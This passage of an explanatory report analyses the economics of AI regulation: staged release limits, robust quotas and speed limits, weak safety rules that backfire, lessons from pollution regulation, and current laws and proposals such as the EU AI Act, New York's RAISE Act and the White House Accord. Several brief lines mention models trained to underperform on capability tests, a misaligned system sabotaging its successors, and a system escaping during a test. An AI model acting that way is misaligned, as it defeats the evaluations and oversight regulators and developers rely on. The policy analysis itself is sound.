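$$0.5\sqrt{m/0.1} - 4.5m$$

which is about 3.1 per cent of the population. A test of that size has a 56 per cent chance of revealing the truth. If it reveals nothing, she wants the developer to withdraw the system.

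The regulator could make the developer pay for any harm that occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this leads to the right choices if the regulator and developer share the same beliefs. But the optimistic developer earns 1 per user and expects to pay only 0.55 for harm, so it releases the system to everyone at once.

The regulator could instead charge a tax of 5.5 per user in advance, based on her own estimate of the harm, and adjust it after the test results. That prevents the immediate release. However, the developer is 95 per cent sure that the test will clear its system, so it values the test almost twice as much as she does and runs one that is three times too large. A higher tax would fix this, but the right rate depends on what the developer believes. Asking developers won't help, since they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

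| Rule | Test by the optimistic developer | Test by a developer who agrees with the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for actual harm | Full release | 3.1% |
| Tax of 5.5 per user | 10% | 3.1% |
| Tax of 9.6 per user | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Limit of 3.1% on the test | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The last row shows the first stage of the remedy that Guerreiro and colleagues propose. The regulator either approves a system for release or limits it to a test of a certain size. In the second stage, she uses the test results to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. They prove that this achieves the first best without her having to know what developers believe. Every developer wants to sell at least as many licences as the limit allows, so the same limit works for all. The rule is still targeted, because the limit depends on how dangerous she thinks the system is.

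A tax could reproduce this limit, just as Kaplow and Shavell's tax schedules can reproduce a cap, but it would have to take all the revenue of any developer whose test was the wrong size.

#### When developers cannot pay for the harm

*Limited liability* caps what a company can be made to pay, however much harm it does. Guerreiro and colleagues set the cap at the developer's sales revenue in the same period. In the example, the developer then pays at most 1 per user, even if the harm is 11. A developer that agrees with the regulator about the danger would expect to pay 0.5 and earn 1, so it too would release the system at once.

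A tax charged in advance works better, but not perfectly. Once a test has shown that a system is harmful, the tax takes all the revenue from selling it, so the developer has no reason to release it. But during the test, the most the developer can lose is its revenue from the participants. A larger test therefore costs it nothing, and it tests on too many people. The two-stage rule avoids both problems because the regulator limits use directly instead of relying on a financial penalty to deter the developer.

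Taxes and liability work better when developers know far more about the risks than the regulator does, mostly agree with the regulator, and can be held to account in court. Guerreiro and colleagues think the US approach to AI suits those conditions.

They also argue that limited releases are more realistic than critics once thought. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before wider use. Anthropic restricted the release voluntarily, but in the paper's model, a developer left to itself will usually test less cautiously than society would want.

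#### What the two-stage rule takes for granted

The first best in this model is the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the regulator's caution does harm. With a true risk of 5 per cent, immediate release would be worth 1.4 per head over the two periods, but the two-stage rule would be worth only 0.54, partly because the regulator withdraws the system whenever the test reveals nothing.

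The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which isn't true of a system that could escape during the test. If a release can't be reversed, the second stage is no use, and the regulator should allow the systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm.

### A fixed fee and a hard limit

In that model, everyone sees the test results. A real developer may keep what it learns to itself, and the regulator may not know how fast it learns or whether it learns anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for a rule that works well despite this. For each possible rule, they consider every way the developer might learn and find the lowest welfare the regulator could expect. They call a rule *robust* if it makes this minimum as high as possible.

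In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer decides how far to take a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and can't undo what it has developed. Given the same beliefs as the regulator, the developer would always go at least as far as the regulator would like. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed fee combined with a hard quota on development is robust. The developer pays the fee to take part and nothing more after that, but must stop when it reaches the quota.

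Suppose each unit of development brings both the developer and the public 1 if the technology is beneficial, and costs both of them 1 if it is harmful. In the harmful case, the public also loses $0.1L^2$, where $L$ is the number of units developed. Both sides start out 60 per cent confident that the technology is beneficial. The quota is the $L$ that maximises their combined expected payoff before anyone learns more:

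$$2(0.6 - 0.4)L - 0.4\times 0.1L^2 = 0.4L - 0.04L^2$$

which gives $L = 5$. The fee is 1, the developer's expected profit from going that far. If the developer learns nothing, the public breaks even on the technology and receives the fee, so the rule guarantees it an expected 1.

If the developer learns more about whether the technology is harmful, the public can only gain. The developer will stop if it finds that the technology is harmful, because it would lose money by continuing. Because there is no tax on each further unit, it has no reason to stop when the public would prefer it to continue. If it learns the truth as soon as it has paid the fee, the public's expected payoff is 4 instead of 1.

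The quota protects the public against a developer that is only slightly too confident. Suppose the regulator charges a tax of 0.5 per unit and sets no quota. A developer that is 76 per cent confident expects to make 0.52 per unit before tax, so it keeps developing for as long as it can. At 100 units, the public's expected loss is 138, even after counting the tax revenue. A higher tax doesn't solve the problem unless it stops development altogether, because a slightly more confident developer would still continue.

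Koh and Sanguanmoo show that for many rules without a quota, the worst way for a developer to learn is from the absence of bad news. Each stretch without an accident makes the developer just confident enough to continue. This seems a realistic worry for AI, because if disasters are rare but very large, a developer can go a long time without one and wrongly conclude that its technology is safe.

If the technology is good, the quota can prevent large gains. A developer that knows for certain that its technology is beneficial still has to stop at 5 units, even though both it and the public would gain if it continued. It cannot prove this to the regulator, and any tax schedule that let it continue could also let an overconfident developer continue. A regulator with a fair idea of how developers learn might do better on average with a different rule. The theorem is therefore a reason to use a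 hard quota when the regulator knows very little, but it does not show that hard quotas usually produce the highest welfare.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the regulator cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones, the best quota depends only on her own information. She should adjust the quota as she learns more, but a developer's claim that its technology is safe shouldn't change it unless she can check the claim.

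The model has only one developer, but its result matters for an industry with many. If several developers look the same to the regulator, she has no basis for giving them different quotas, so the robust rule would set the same quota for all of them. Better information about each developer would justify different quotas.

### Speed limits that adapt

Developers in the 2024 model learn only by taking the technology further. But some dangers emerge over time even if nobody develops or releases anything new. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes learning from both further development and the passage of time. The robust rule in this model is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a technology may expand in each period, which the regulator changes as she learns more. The rule no longer includes a fee, because this model doesn't count the revenue as a benefit.

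The regulator finds the limit by working out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it and knew only what she knows now. Suppose a company can deploy up to 10 units of a technology over two years and can't withdraw them afterwards. Each unit adds 1 a year to social welfare if the technology is beneficial and subtracts 2 a year if it is harmful, and the regulator thinks these are equally likely. Running one unit for a year will reveal which is true.

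| Units in the first year | Units in the second year | Expected welfare over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 10 if beneficial, 1 if harmful | 3.5 |

The regulator should therefore allow 1 unit in the first year and raise the limit to 10 only if the results are good. A developer that counted a fifth of the harm would deploy all 10 at once, because it would expect to make 6 that way and 5.1 by starting with 1 unit.

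The developer can go more slowly than the limit. In the model, it is more willing to take risks than the public, so if it holds back, it must have learned something that would make the public want to hold back too. For instance, a developer that already knows the technology is harmful won't deploy even the first unit. The freedom to go slower has no benefit if the developer ignores the harm completely, like the careless one in the two-developer example, which always runs at the limit.

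In the 2026 paper, the adaptive speed limit is robust in two senses. It is learning-robust, which means it has the best worst case over all the ways the developer might learn. It is also dually robust, which means it has the best worst case when the regulator is unsure both how the developer might learn and how much of the harm and benefit the developer takes into account.

A *time-consistent* rule is one that the regulator will still want to follow later, whatever happens in the meantime. More exactly, there is never an alternative to the rest of the rule that is at least as good for the public in every case she still considers possible, and better in some. A cap of 1 unit for both years would fail this test, because she would want to raise it after a good first year. A developer that expected this could also change its behaviour to influence the new rule.

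Several rules can be dually robust at the outset. For example, the regulator might pay developers to expand up to the limit without making the worst case worse. But she would later want to stop paying, because the money discourages developers from holding back when they learn something worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both dually robust and time-consistent, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels.

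Going slowly may also give people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become beneficial over time but is less likely to do so at larger scales. The regulator then sets a limit that accounts for the extra benefit of waiting. How strict the limit should be depends on how quickly safety improves, which is also the main uncertainty in Gan's work on pauses.

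The theorems don't determine how fast AI should advance now. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The attack on Hugging Face took place the following month. The theorems also don't settle who should set the limit or how to enforce it. The model has a single developer, so it doesn't cover cases where some companies obey the limit and others evade it.

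### When rules apply only to the companies that adapt AI

A regulator who can't judge how safe general-purpose AI models are may find it easier to inspect the products that specialist companies build on them, such as a medical screening tool. Sector-specific taxes also target how AI is used. But a rule for specialist companies can change how much safety work the developer of the underlying model does.

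*The Backfiring Effect* models this in two steps. The general-purpose developer first brings its technology to a safety level $g$. The specialist then raises it to a final level $s$. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest example, with revenue equal to $s$ and an equal split, their profits are

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}s - g^2}_{\text{general-purpose developer}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}s - (s-g)^2}_{\text{specialist}}$$

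Without regulation, the general-purpose developer and the specialist each add 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which it already exceeds. The general-purpose developer now knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 even without its help, so it stops doing any safety work.

| Minimum safety level | Added by general-purpose developer | Added by specialist | Final safety | General-purpose developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
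|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the general-purpose developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, but a weaker minimum can lower it further. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the general-purpose developer to stop its safety work, and final safety drops to that minimum, a fall of up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, while one below 0.375 changes nothing because the general-purpose developer would lose too much revenue by leaving all the work to the specialist.

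The range of harmful minimums is narrower if the specialist gets more of the revenue. If the general-purpose developer gets only a tenth, the range is 0.475 to 0.5. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that in this version of the model, whenever both companies get part of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist alone reduces safety.

Rules for both companies can make both better off, as in the last row of the table. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the general-purpose developer had done its part. A legal minimum for both removes that temptation. The paper proves that small increases above the unregulated levels always raise both companies' profits, but a much higher minimum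 could make the product unprofitable.

A larger example in the paper has three specialists, and companies choose performance as well as safety. A minimum for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum for the general-purpose developer prevents this and makes the least safe product safer.

These results depend on customers paying for safety. If they don't, neither company has a reason to do safety work without a rule, so there is no voluntary effort for a weak minimum to displace. The companies would also no longer profit from a stricter minimum. A weak rule for specialists is therefore most likely to backfire where customers already pay for safety, and least likely to do so where the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

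## How much have uniform rules lost in other industries?

Nobody has measured how much welfare a uniform limit on AI would lose compared with targeted rules. Economists have measured the equivalent loss from uniform air pollution rules, because they can record what a car or power station emits and estimate the harm. Some of these rules capture less than a third of the attainable gain, while others lose almost nothing.

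### One fuel tax for clean and dirty cars

A fuel tax charges every driver the same amount per gallon, although some cars pollute far more per gallon than others. Knittel and Sandler (2013), in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, worked out how much this matters in California, where most cars have to pass regular smog checks. They used about 120 million records of these checks to estimate each car's emissions of three pollutants and how far it was driven between checks. They could then see which cars people drove less when petrol prices rose.

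The best single tax would have removed about 30 per cent of the welfare loss from this pollution between 1998 and 2008, while a tax fitted to each car would have removed all of it. The published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), reports a similar share, less than a third.

| Tax on fuel | Share of the welfare loss removed |
|---|---|
| One rate for all of California | 30% |
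| A rate for each county | 35% |
| A rate for each age of car | 66% |
| A rate for each county and age | 73% |

Setting the tax rate by a car's age closes about half the gap between the single tax and ideal targeting. Age is an imperfect guide to how much a car pollutes, but the state already knows each car's age. It could collect the tax at the smog check, based on the miles driven since the previous check.

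The single tax does badly because a small number of cars do much of the damage. Even a tax set at the average harm per gallon would overcharge more than 72 per cent of vehicles. Knittel and Sandler also derive a formula for the share, assuming that harm follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very dirty cars:

$$\text{share} = e^{-\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{1 + CV^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the logarithm of harm. The second form is the share formula from the two-developer example. In the California data, $\sigma^2$ is about 1.47, so the standard deviation of harm is about 1.8 times the mean. The formula then gives a share of 23 per cent, fairly close to the 30 per cent from the full simulation.

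Drivers of dirty cars also respond more to the price of fuel. A 10 per cent rise in the price reduces driving by about 2.9 per cent among the quarter of cars that emit the most nitrogen oxides, and has almost no effect among the cleanest quarter. Diamond's rule therefore sets the tax above the average harm. In 1998, the average harm was 61 cents a gallon and the best tax was 86 cents. The higher rate makes little difference to welfare, because it comes closer to the harm done by the dirtiest cars but overcharges the clean ones by more. A tax set at the average harm would have removed 27 per cent of the loss.

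Removing the worst polluters helps much more. If the dirtiest 1 per cent of cars were off the road, the best single tax on the rest would remove 38 per cent of the loss instead of 30. If the dirtiest quarter were gone, it would remove 58 per cent. Scrapping that many cars might be too expensive, but in other industries a regulator who can identify only the very worst firms could stop those and put a common limit on everyone else.

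A single tax also does much better when part of the harm is the same for everyone. A gallon of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide in any car, so a fuel tax is the right tool for climate damage. When Knittel and Sandler add a climate cost of more than 20 cents a gallon, the single tax removes most of the combined loss from climate damage and local pollution, and at $1 a gallon it removes just over 80 per cent. Cars still differ as much in the local pollution they cause, but those differences are a smaller part of the total harm.

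Not all studies find such large losses. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Control of Car Pollution*, simulated taxes on petrol, engine size and vehicle age, and found that some combinations of uniform rates perform quite well even though drivers and cars differ a great deal. The results differ partly because a tax that depends on engine size and age is already partly targeted, and partly because of the data. Fullerton and West had to match emissions from a small inspection programme to a survey of household spending, whereas Knittel and Sandler had test results for individual cars and found that a petrol tax alone did much worse than the earlier work had suggested. Approximate data may miss the few very dirty cars that make a single tax perform badly.

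### How well does the rule predict harm?

Most rules depend on something easier to observe than harm. Jacobsen and colleagues applied their regression method to four such rules and found small losses in two and large losses in the other two.

The first case is the official fuel-economy rating of cars in the United States. A change in the government's testing procedure made it possible to compare the old ratings with more accurate ones. A policy based on the old ratings would have achieved more than 95 per cent of the gain from an ideal policy. The errors in the old ratings were small compared with the real differences between cars.

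A fuel-economy rating is a much worse guide to how much carbon a car will emit over its lifetime. Two cars with the same rating can be driven very different distances before they are scrapped, and one driven twice as far emits twice as much. The rating accounts for only 29 per cent of the variation in average lifetime emissions between models. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that fuel-economy rules achieve a quarter to a third of the gain from rules also based on how long cars last.

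The other two cases concern electricity. A refrigerator causes different emissions in different parts of the United States because the power stations differ, but a rule that ignores location loses little. The cost of generating electricity changes from hour to hour, and tariffs that vary only by time of day or date achieve just a modest part of the gain from prices that follow the actual cost.

The 29 per cent for lifetime emissions isn't comparable with the 30 per cent for California's fuel tax, because the 29 per cent leaves out the gain from a flat charge on every car. Suppose lifetime emissions had a standard deviation of a quarter of the mean. A flat charge per car would then capture 94 per cent of the gain over having no policy, and basing the charge on the rating would raise this to 96 per cent. A rule based on a poor predictor of harm can still be nearly as good as ideal targeting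 if harm doesn't vary much.

### When the costs of compliance differ

A uniform rule can also waste money by requiring the same effort from firms whose costs differ. In 1990, the United States set a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations that was to fall to 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. Each generating unit received tradable permits. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) estimated each unit's cost of cutting emissions and used these estimates to compare ways of meeting the limit in 2010.

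| Rule | Cost per year (1995 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Compulsory scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas | $2.6 billion |
| The same emission rate for every unit | $1.82 billion |
| Permits, if firms trade until no cheaper cuts remain | $1.04 billion |

Trading could save $784 million a year, or 43 per cent of the cost of the uniform emission rate. But the table shows that one uniform rule can be much cheaper than another. About half the saving from replacing compulsory scrubbers with permits comes from letting firms choose how to meet a uniform standard.

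An earlier official estimate had put the savings from trading at $3.1 billion a year. Carlson and colleagues found much smaller savings, partly because low-sulphur coal had become cheaper. Cheaper transport of that coal to distant power stations had also made stations' costs more alike, and a uniform rule wastes less when firms face similar costs.

The market doesn't seem to have saved any money in its first two years. Carlson and colleagues estimate that firms spent $832 million on compliance in 1995, when a uniform emission rate would have cost $802 million for the same total emissions. The gap was wider in 1996, at $910 million against $777 million. Firms were new to trading, and some state regulators had encouraged them to install scrubbers to protect the jobs of high-sulphur coal miners.

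Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, studied the programme once it covered all the larger power stations. They estimate that it saved about $200 million in 2002 across 761 generating units, compared with a uniform emission rate. They consider this a lower bound, because the limit they model for that year was looser than the long-run one and they leave out the benefit of saving permits for later.

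These savings come from differences in cost alone. A permit allowed a unit to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide anywhere, even though a ton does more damage near a large population. Trading tended to move emissions from thinly populated western areas to the Midwest and East. Chan and colleagues estimate that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion (about 1.8 per cent) higher than if each unit had kept to its own permits. They warn against subtracting this from the $200 million, because the two figures cover different sets of power stations. Health damage was slightly lower under trading than it would have been under a uniform emission rate for the same 761 units.

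Uniform standards can also bring benefits that a comparison of costs leaves out. Suppose two power stations may each emit 10 tons, but one emits only 7 because clean coal is its cheapest fuel. Total emissions are 17 tons. If the stations can trade, the clean one sells its 3 spare permits and emissions rise to 20. If the 3 extra tons do more harm than the buyer saves, the trade lowers welfare. Carlson and colleagues cite *The Net Benefits of Incentive-Based Regulation* (Oates, Portney and McGartland, 1989) for the point that trading uses up this slack. That study compared uniform standards with incentive-based rules for air pollution in Baltimore, and counted the benefits of cleaner air as well as the costs of control.

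A better permit system can avoid the problem. *Marketable Permits for the Prevention of Environmental Deterioration* (McGartland and Oates, 1985) had already proposed one that would lower costs and leave the air cleaner than the existing rules did.

### When targeting relies on wrong estimates

Fowlie and Muller (2019), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, tested the effect of weighting permits by damage in a large US trading programme for nitrogen oxides. Under such a rule, a ton of pollution that does three times as much harm requires three times as many permits. With perfect information, this weighting always raises welfare. But cutting emissions appears to have cost more than regulators expected, and in that case ordinary one-for-one trading could do better. In the 2013 working-paper version, they estimate that weighting the permits would have reduced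 welfare compared with the programme as it was.

In a simple example of how this can happen, one power station does 6 units of harm per ton emitted and another does 2. The regulator expects a cut of $r$ tons to cost either station $r^2/2$ and sets the number of permits accordingly, but cuts at the more harmful station actually cost twice that.

| Rule | Gain if costs are as expected | Gain if cuts at the more harmful station cost double |
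|---|---|---|
| One-for-one trading | 16 | 5.3 |
| Trading weighted by harm | 20 | 3.6 |
| A single tax of 4 per ton | 16 | 8 |
| Taxes of 6 and 2 per ton | 20 | 11 |

Weighted trading requires the biggest cuts from the more harmful station, so the regulator's mistake about that station's costs is more serious. A tax avoids this because the station can respond to its high costs by cutting less. Fowlie and Muller likewise find that taxes based on each source's damage remain better than a uniform tax even when costs differ from what regulators expected.

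Taxes give no such protection against mistakes about harm. If the regulator confuses the two stations and taxes the less harmful one at 6, the gain drops from 20 to 4, while a single tax of 4 still gains 16. With costs as expected, separate taxes are better on average only if she identifies the more harmful station correctly more than three times in four. An audit needed the same accuracy in the example of careless and compliant developers.

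Regulators have a good chance of targeting air pollution rules well. An article from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, describes a model that calculated the damage from an extra ton of each of six pollutants at 10,000 sources. The damage differed greatly between places. A separate Cato article argues that rules on fine particles should be set locally, because controls have brought large net benefits in Los Angeles and large net costs in Idaho, and pollution in one hardly affects the other. That argument would not apply to an AI catastrophe that spread across borders.

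### How much of this applies to AI?

If harm per unit of compute were as unequal as harm per gallon of petrol in California, the formula implies that the best uniform control would achieve about 23 per cent of the attainable gain. But there are only a few frontier developers, compared with millions of cars, which limits how unequal the developers' harms can be. With $n$ developers of equal size and the same benefit curve, the best uniform control's share of the gain can't fall below $1/n$, even if one developer does all the harm. With five developers, that minimum is 20 per cent, and the share rises to 42 per cent if one does eight times as much harm per unit of compute as each of the others.

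With so few developers, a regulator could put inspectors inside every frontier lab, but she couldn't use statistics to discover which features predict harm. Knittel and Sandler had millions of cars to compare, so they could show that a car's age is a good predictor of the harm it does and that its county is a poor one. With half a dozen labs and no record of catastrophes, nobody can calculate how well model size or a safety audit predicts catastrophic harm. Any figure for the share in AI therefore depends on somebody's judgement of the danger from each developer.

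Knittel and Sandler expect cars to pollute more on the road than in the smog check, because some owners cheat, tamper with the equipment between tests or put off repairs until the next test is due. An AI developer could likewise become less careful after an audit.

Timing is another difference. The sulphur dioxide market could go two years without saving money and do no irreparable harm, but in the scenario Gan uses, the whole dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed. A targeted rule that works well only after people learn to use it may therefore be worth less for AI than a cruder limit that works immediately. A government can also raise a pollution tax the year after setting it too low, but correcting an AI rule would not help after an irreversible catastrophe.

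The pollution studies measure what a uniform rule loses by treating different firms alike. Power stations don't race each other to emit sulphur dioxide, so the studies also don't capture anything like the gain in Gan's model from slowing identical labs together. A careful developer may do some harm simply by moving fast, if that makes careless rivals hurry. This harm would be like the carbon dioxide from petrol, which is the same per litre whichever car burns it. In the two-developer example, adding 2 of harm per unit for both developers raises the share captured by the best common cap from 50 to 69 per cent.

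## Where do current laws and proposals fall between uniform and targeted?

Several of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States use a *compute threshold*. A developer whose model took more than a certain amount of compute to train has to test it, report on it or let officials inspect it, but may then carry on. None of the main laws caps the compute a developer may use.

In the two-developer example, suppose anyone who uses more than 6 units must carry out safety duties that cost 2. Both developers would stay at 10, because each would lose 8 by dropping to 6. The duties would cost 4 in total, which would be a net loss if they had no other effect. Their benefit would equal their cost if they lowered the careless developer's harm by 5 per cent, and a 25 per cent reduction would do as much good as the best common cap. A cap reduces harm even if inspectors learn nothing, but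 the benefit of this kind of threshold depends on the quality of the scrutiny it triggers.

### Laws that use compute thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, unless it shows that its model is an exception.

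Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

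The value of these powers depends mostly on how accurately officials can judge a model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. In the audit example, simply trusting labels that were wrong more than a quarter of the time was worse than using a common cap.

Other parts of the Act depend on how people use AI. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the stricter rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were late. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. So in December 2026 the duties that depend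 on compute were in force, while the high-risk rules, which come closest to what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, were still at least a year away. Targeted rules take longer to prepare, which is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving industry.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers should use technical proxies such as compute sparingly, after weighing the risks, the benefits and the alternatives. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents or help an employer choose whom to hire, and its size is a poor guide to the risks of any of these. They think lawmakers choose compute because it is easy to measure, and they would rather lawmakers regulated uses and their effects.

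That is a good argument about harms that arise in use, but a rule about uses would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities can't find dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a regulator can act on compute before the model exists. A poor proxy also does less damage when it only triggers scrutiny, since a harmless developer above the threshold bears some extra costs but keeps its business.

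New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at $10^{26}$ operations. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the count includes later training, such as fine-tuning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Those with revenue above $500 million must also register, must publish and follow a safety framework, and must regularly summarise the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

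The revenue test spares small companies a fixed cost that large ones can easily afford, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new lab could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it had any sales. New York would require it to submit incident reports but not a safety framework. The state would at least know that the lab existed, and could lower the revenue limit later.

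The Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. For a company large enough to need a framework, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Guerreiro and colleagues' analysis of limited liability suggests that a penalty this small will do little to deter a profitable but dangerous release, so the Act probably has to rely on publicity and better information.

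Illinois SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements but adds independent audits of large developers' compliance with safety rules. The audits could expose a developer that ignores its own promises, but a developer can comply and still be dangerous. Passing the audit doesn't exempt a developer from any limit on its activity, so wrongly passing one does less damage than wrongly granting it a licence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report an incident.

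### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies only to the companies that signed it in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. An order in June had already set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

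The Accord has four layers, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses both, and a committee of independent directors reads the audits and enforces fixes to any problems. The Accord has no formal mechanism to enforce the fixes if the directors don't.

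On 3 December, the signatories met officials and agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories will hire the auditors and form the internal teams by the end of 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by then.

The Accord doesn't limit speed, so it leaves in place the competition that drives the race in Gan's model. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can hold back together if they soon see what their rivals are doing, so audits could make voluntary restraint easier. But to reassure companies that it's safe to slow down, the audit reports would have to reach their rivals, or an evaluator the rivals trust, and under the Accord they go to each company's own board.

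### Four ways to slow US developers

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for the US government. It recommends starting with the simplest and then moving to options that would work better but need more preparation. All four apply one rule to every frontier company, but they differ in how closely the rule is tied to the level of danger.

| Option | Rule | What auditors must observe | Uniform or targeted |
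|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers or stands idle | Who is using the compute | Uniform |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Who is using the compute, and whether the company publishes its safety work | Uniform in percentages |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Which tasks count as AI research | Uniform, but strictest when progress is fast |
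| Risk ceiling | For example, no more than a 1% existential risk per company per month | How dangerous each company's plans are | Targeted in effect |

#### A temporary pause

The government could order a pause with very little preparation. Companies might generate training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, but they couldn't train new frontier models.

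The simplest version of this option gives all the compute to customers. In Gan's scenario, this loses most of a pause's safety benefit. The AI Futures Project accepts this version as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce one of the other rules.

#### Minimum shares of compute

Under the second option, each company could use at most 5 per cent of its compute for capability research. A company with ten times as much compute as its rival could use ten times as much for this research, regardless of which company was more dangerous.

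Auditors would need about as much access as a trusted employee has. They would also have to monitor what companies receive from their customers. Otherwise, a company could sell compute to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with its models, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

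The project's own main criticism of fixed shares is that most of the extra time they provide comes early, while models are still fairly weak. It considers time more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. The government could address this by tightening the shares as measured capabilities rise. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests, though the project expects auditors to catch this by training the models further on the same tasks. The criticism is also weaker if early safety knowledge still applies to later models, as it does in Gan's baseline.

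#### Older models for AI research

The third option limits how much AI can speed up its own development. The more models improve in nine months, the more the rule slows a company whose researchers have to use an old one. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate AI research therefore have less reason to oppose this rule than to oppose a compute cap.

The rule would also keep the newest systems from working on their successors, which a misaligned system might try to sabotage. The public could use a new model before the company's own researchers did, which would give people outside the company more time to adapt.

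This rule could hinder safety research, which might need the newest models. An exemption would help, but companies could exploit it. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if it proved too easy to abuse. It advises the government to choose only one of two options: this rule or minimum shares for customers and safety.

#### A ceiling on risk

Under the fourth option, several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company causes an irreversible catastrophe in a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and stop any company's average from exceeding the ceiling. This option rewards safety more directly than the others, because a company could earn more freedom by monitoring its agents more closely or by choosing a safer design.

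A monthly ceiling on risk doesn't limit the total risk, which grows each month. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, their combined risk would reach 42 per cent after 18 months and 60 per cent after 30. If the rule made development take longer, the government would have to lower the ceiling to keep the total from rising.

The result depends above all on the assessors' accuracy. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warns that a government could use a judgement that nobody can disprove to punish a company it dislikes. A rule about shares of compute would make both harder. The project proposes building up a group of competent assessors first, which will probably take a while, and relying on simpler rules in the meantime. METR has assessed the risks at several companies, but its report gives no numerical estimates.

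#### When to begin

The project's members are confident that the government should slow development sharply once AI can do all of software engineering. Their median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow development sharply now, though all of them favour trying out a moderate slowdown.

They also estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely. That estimate depends partly on how much Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, so a US slowdown would slow them too. Still, a rule that covers only US companies probably can't delay AI progress by much more than a year.

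### A cap with a tax below it

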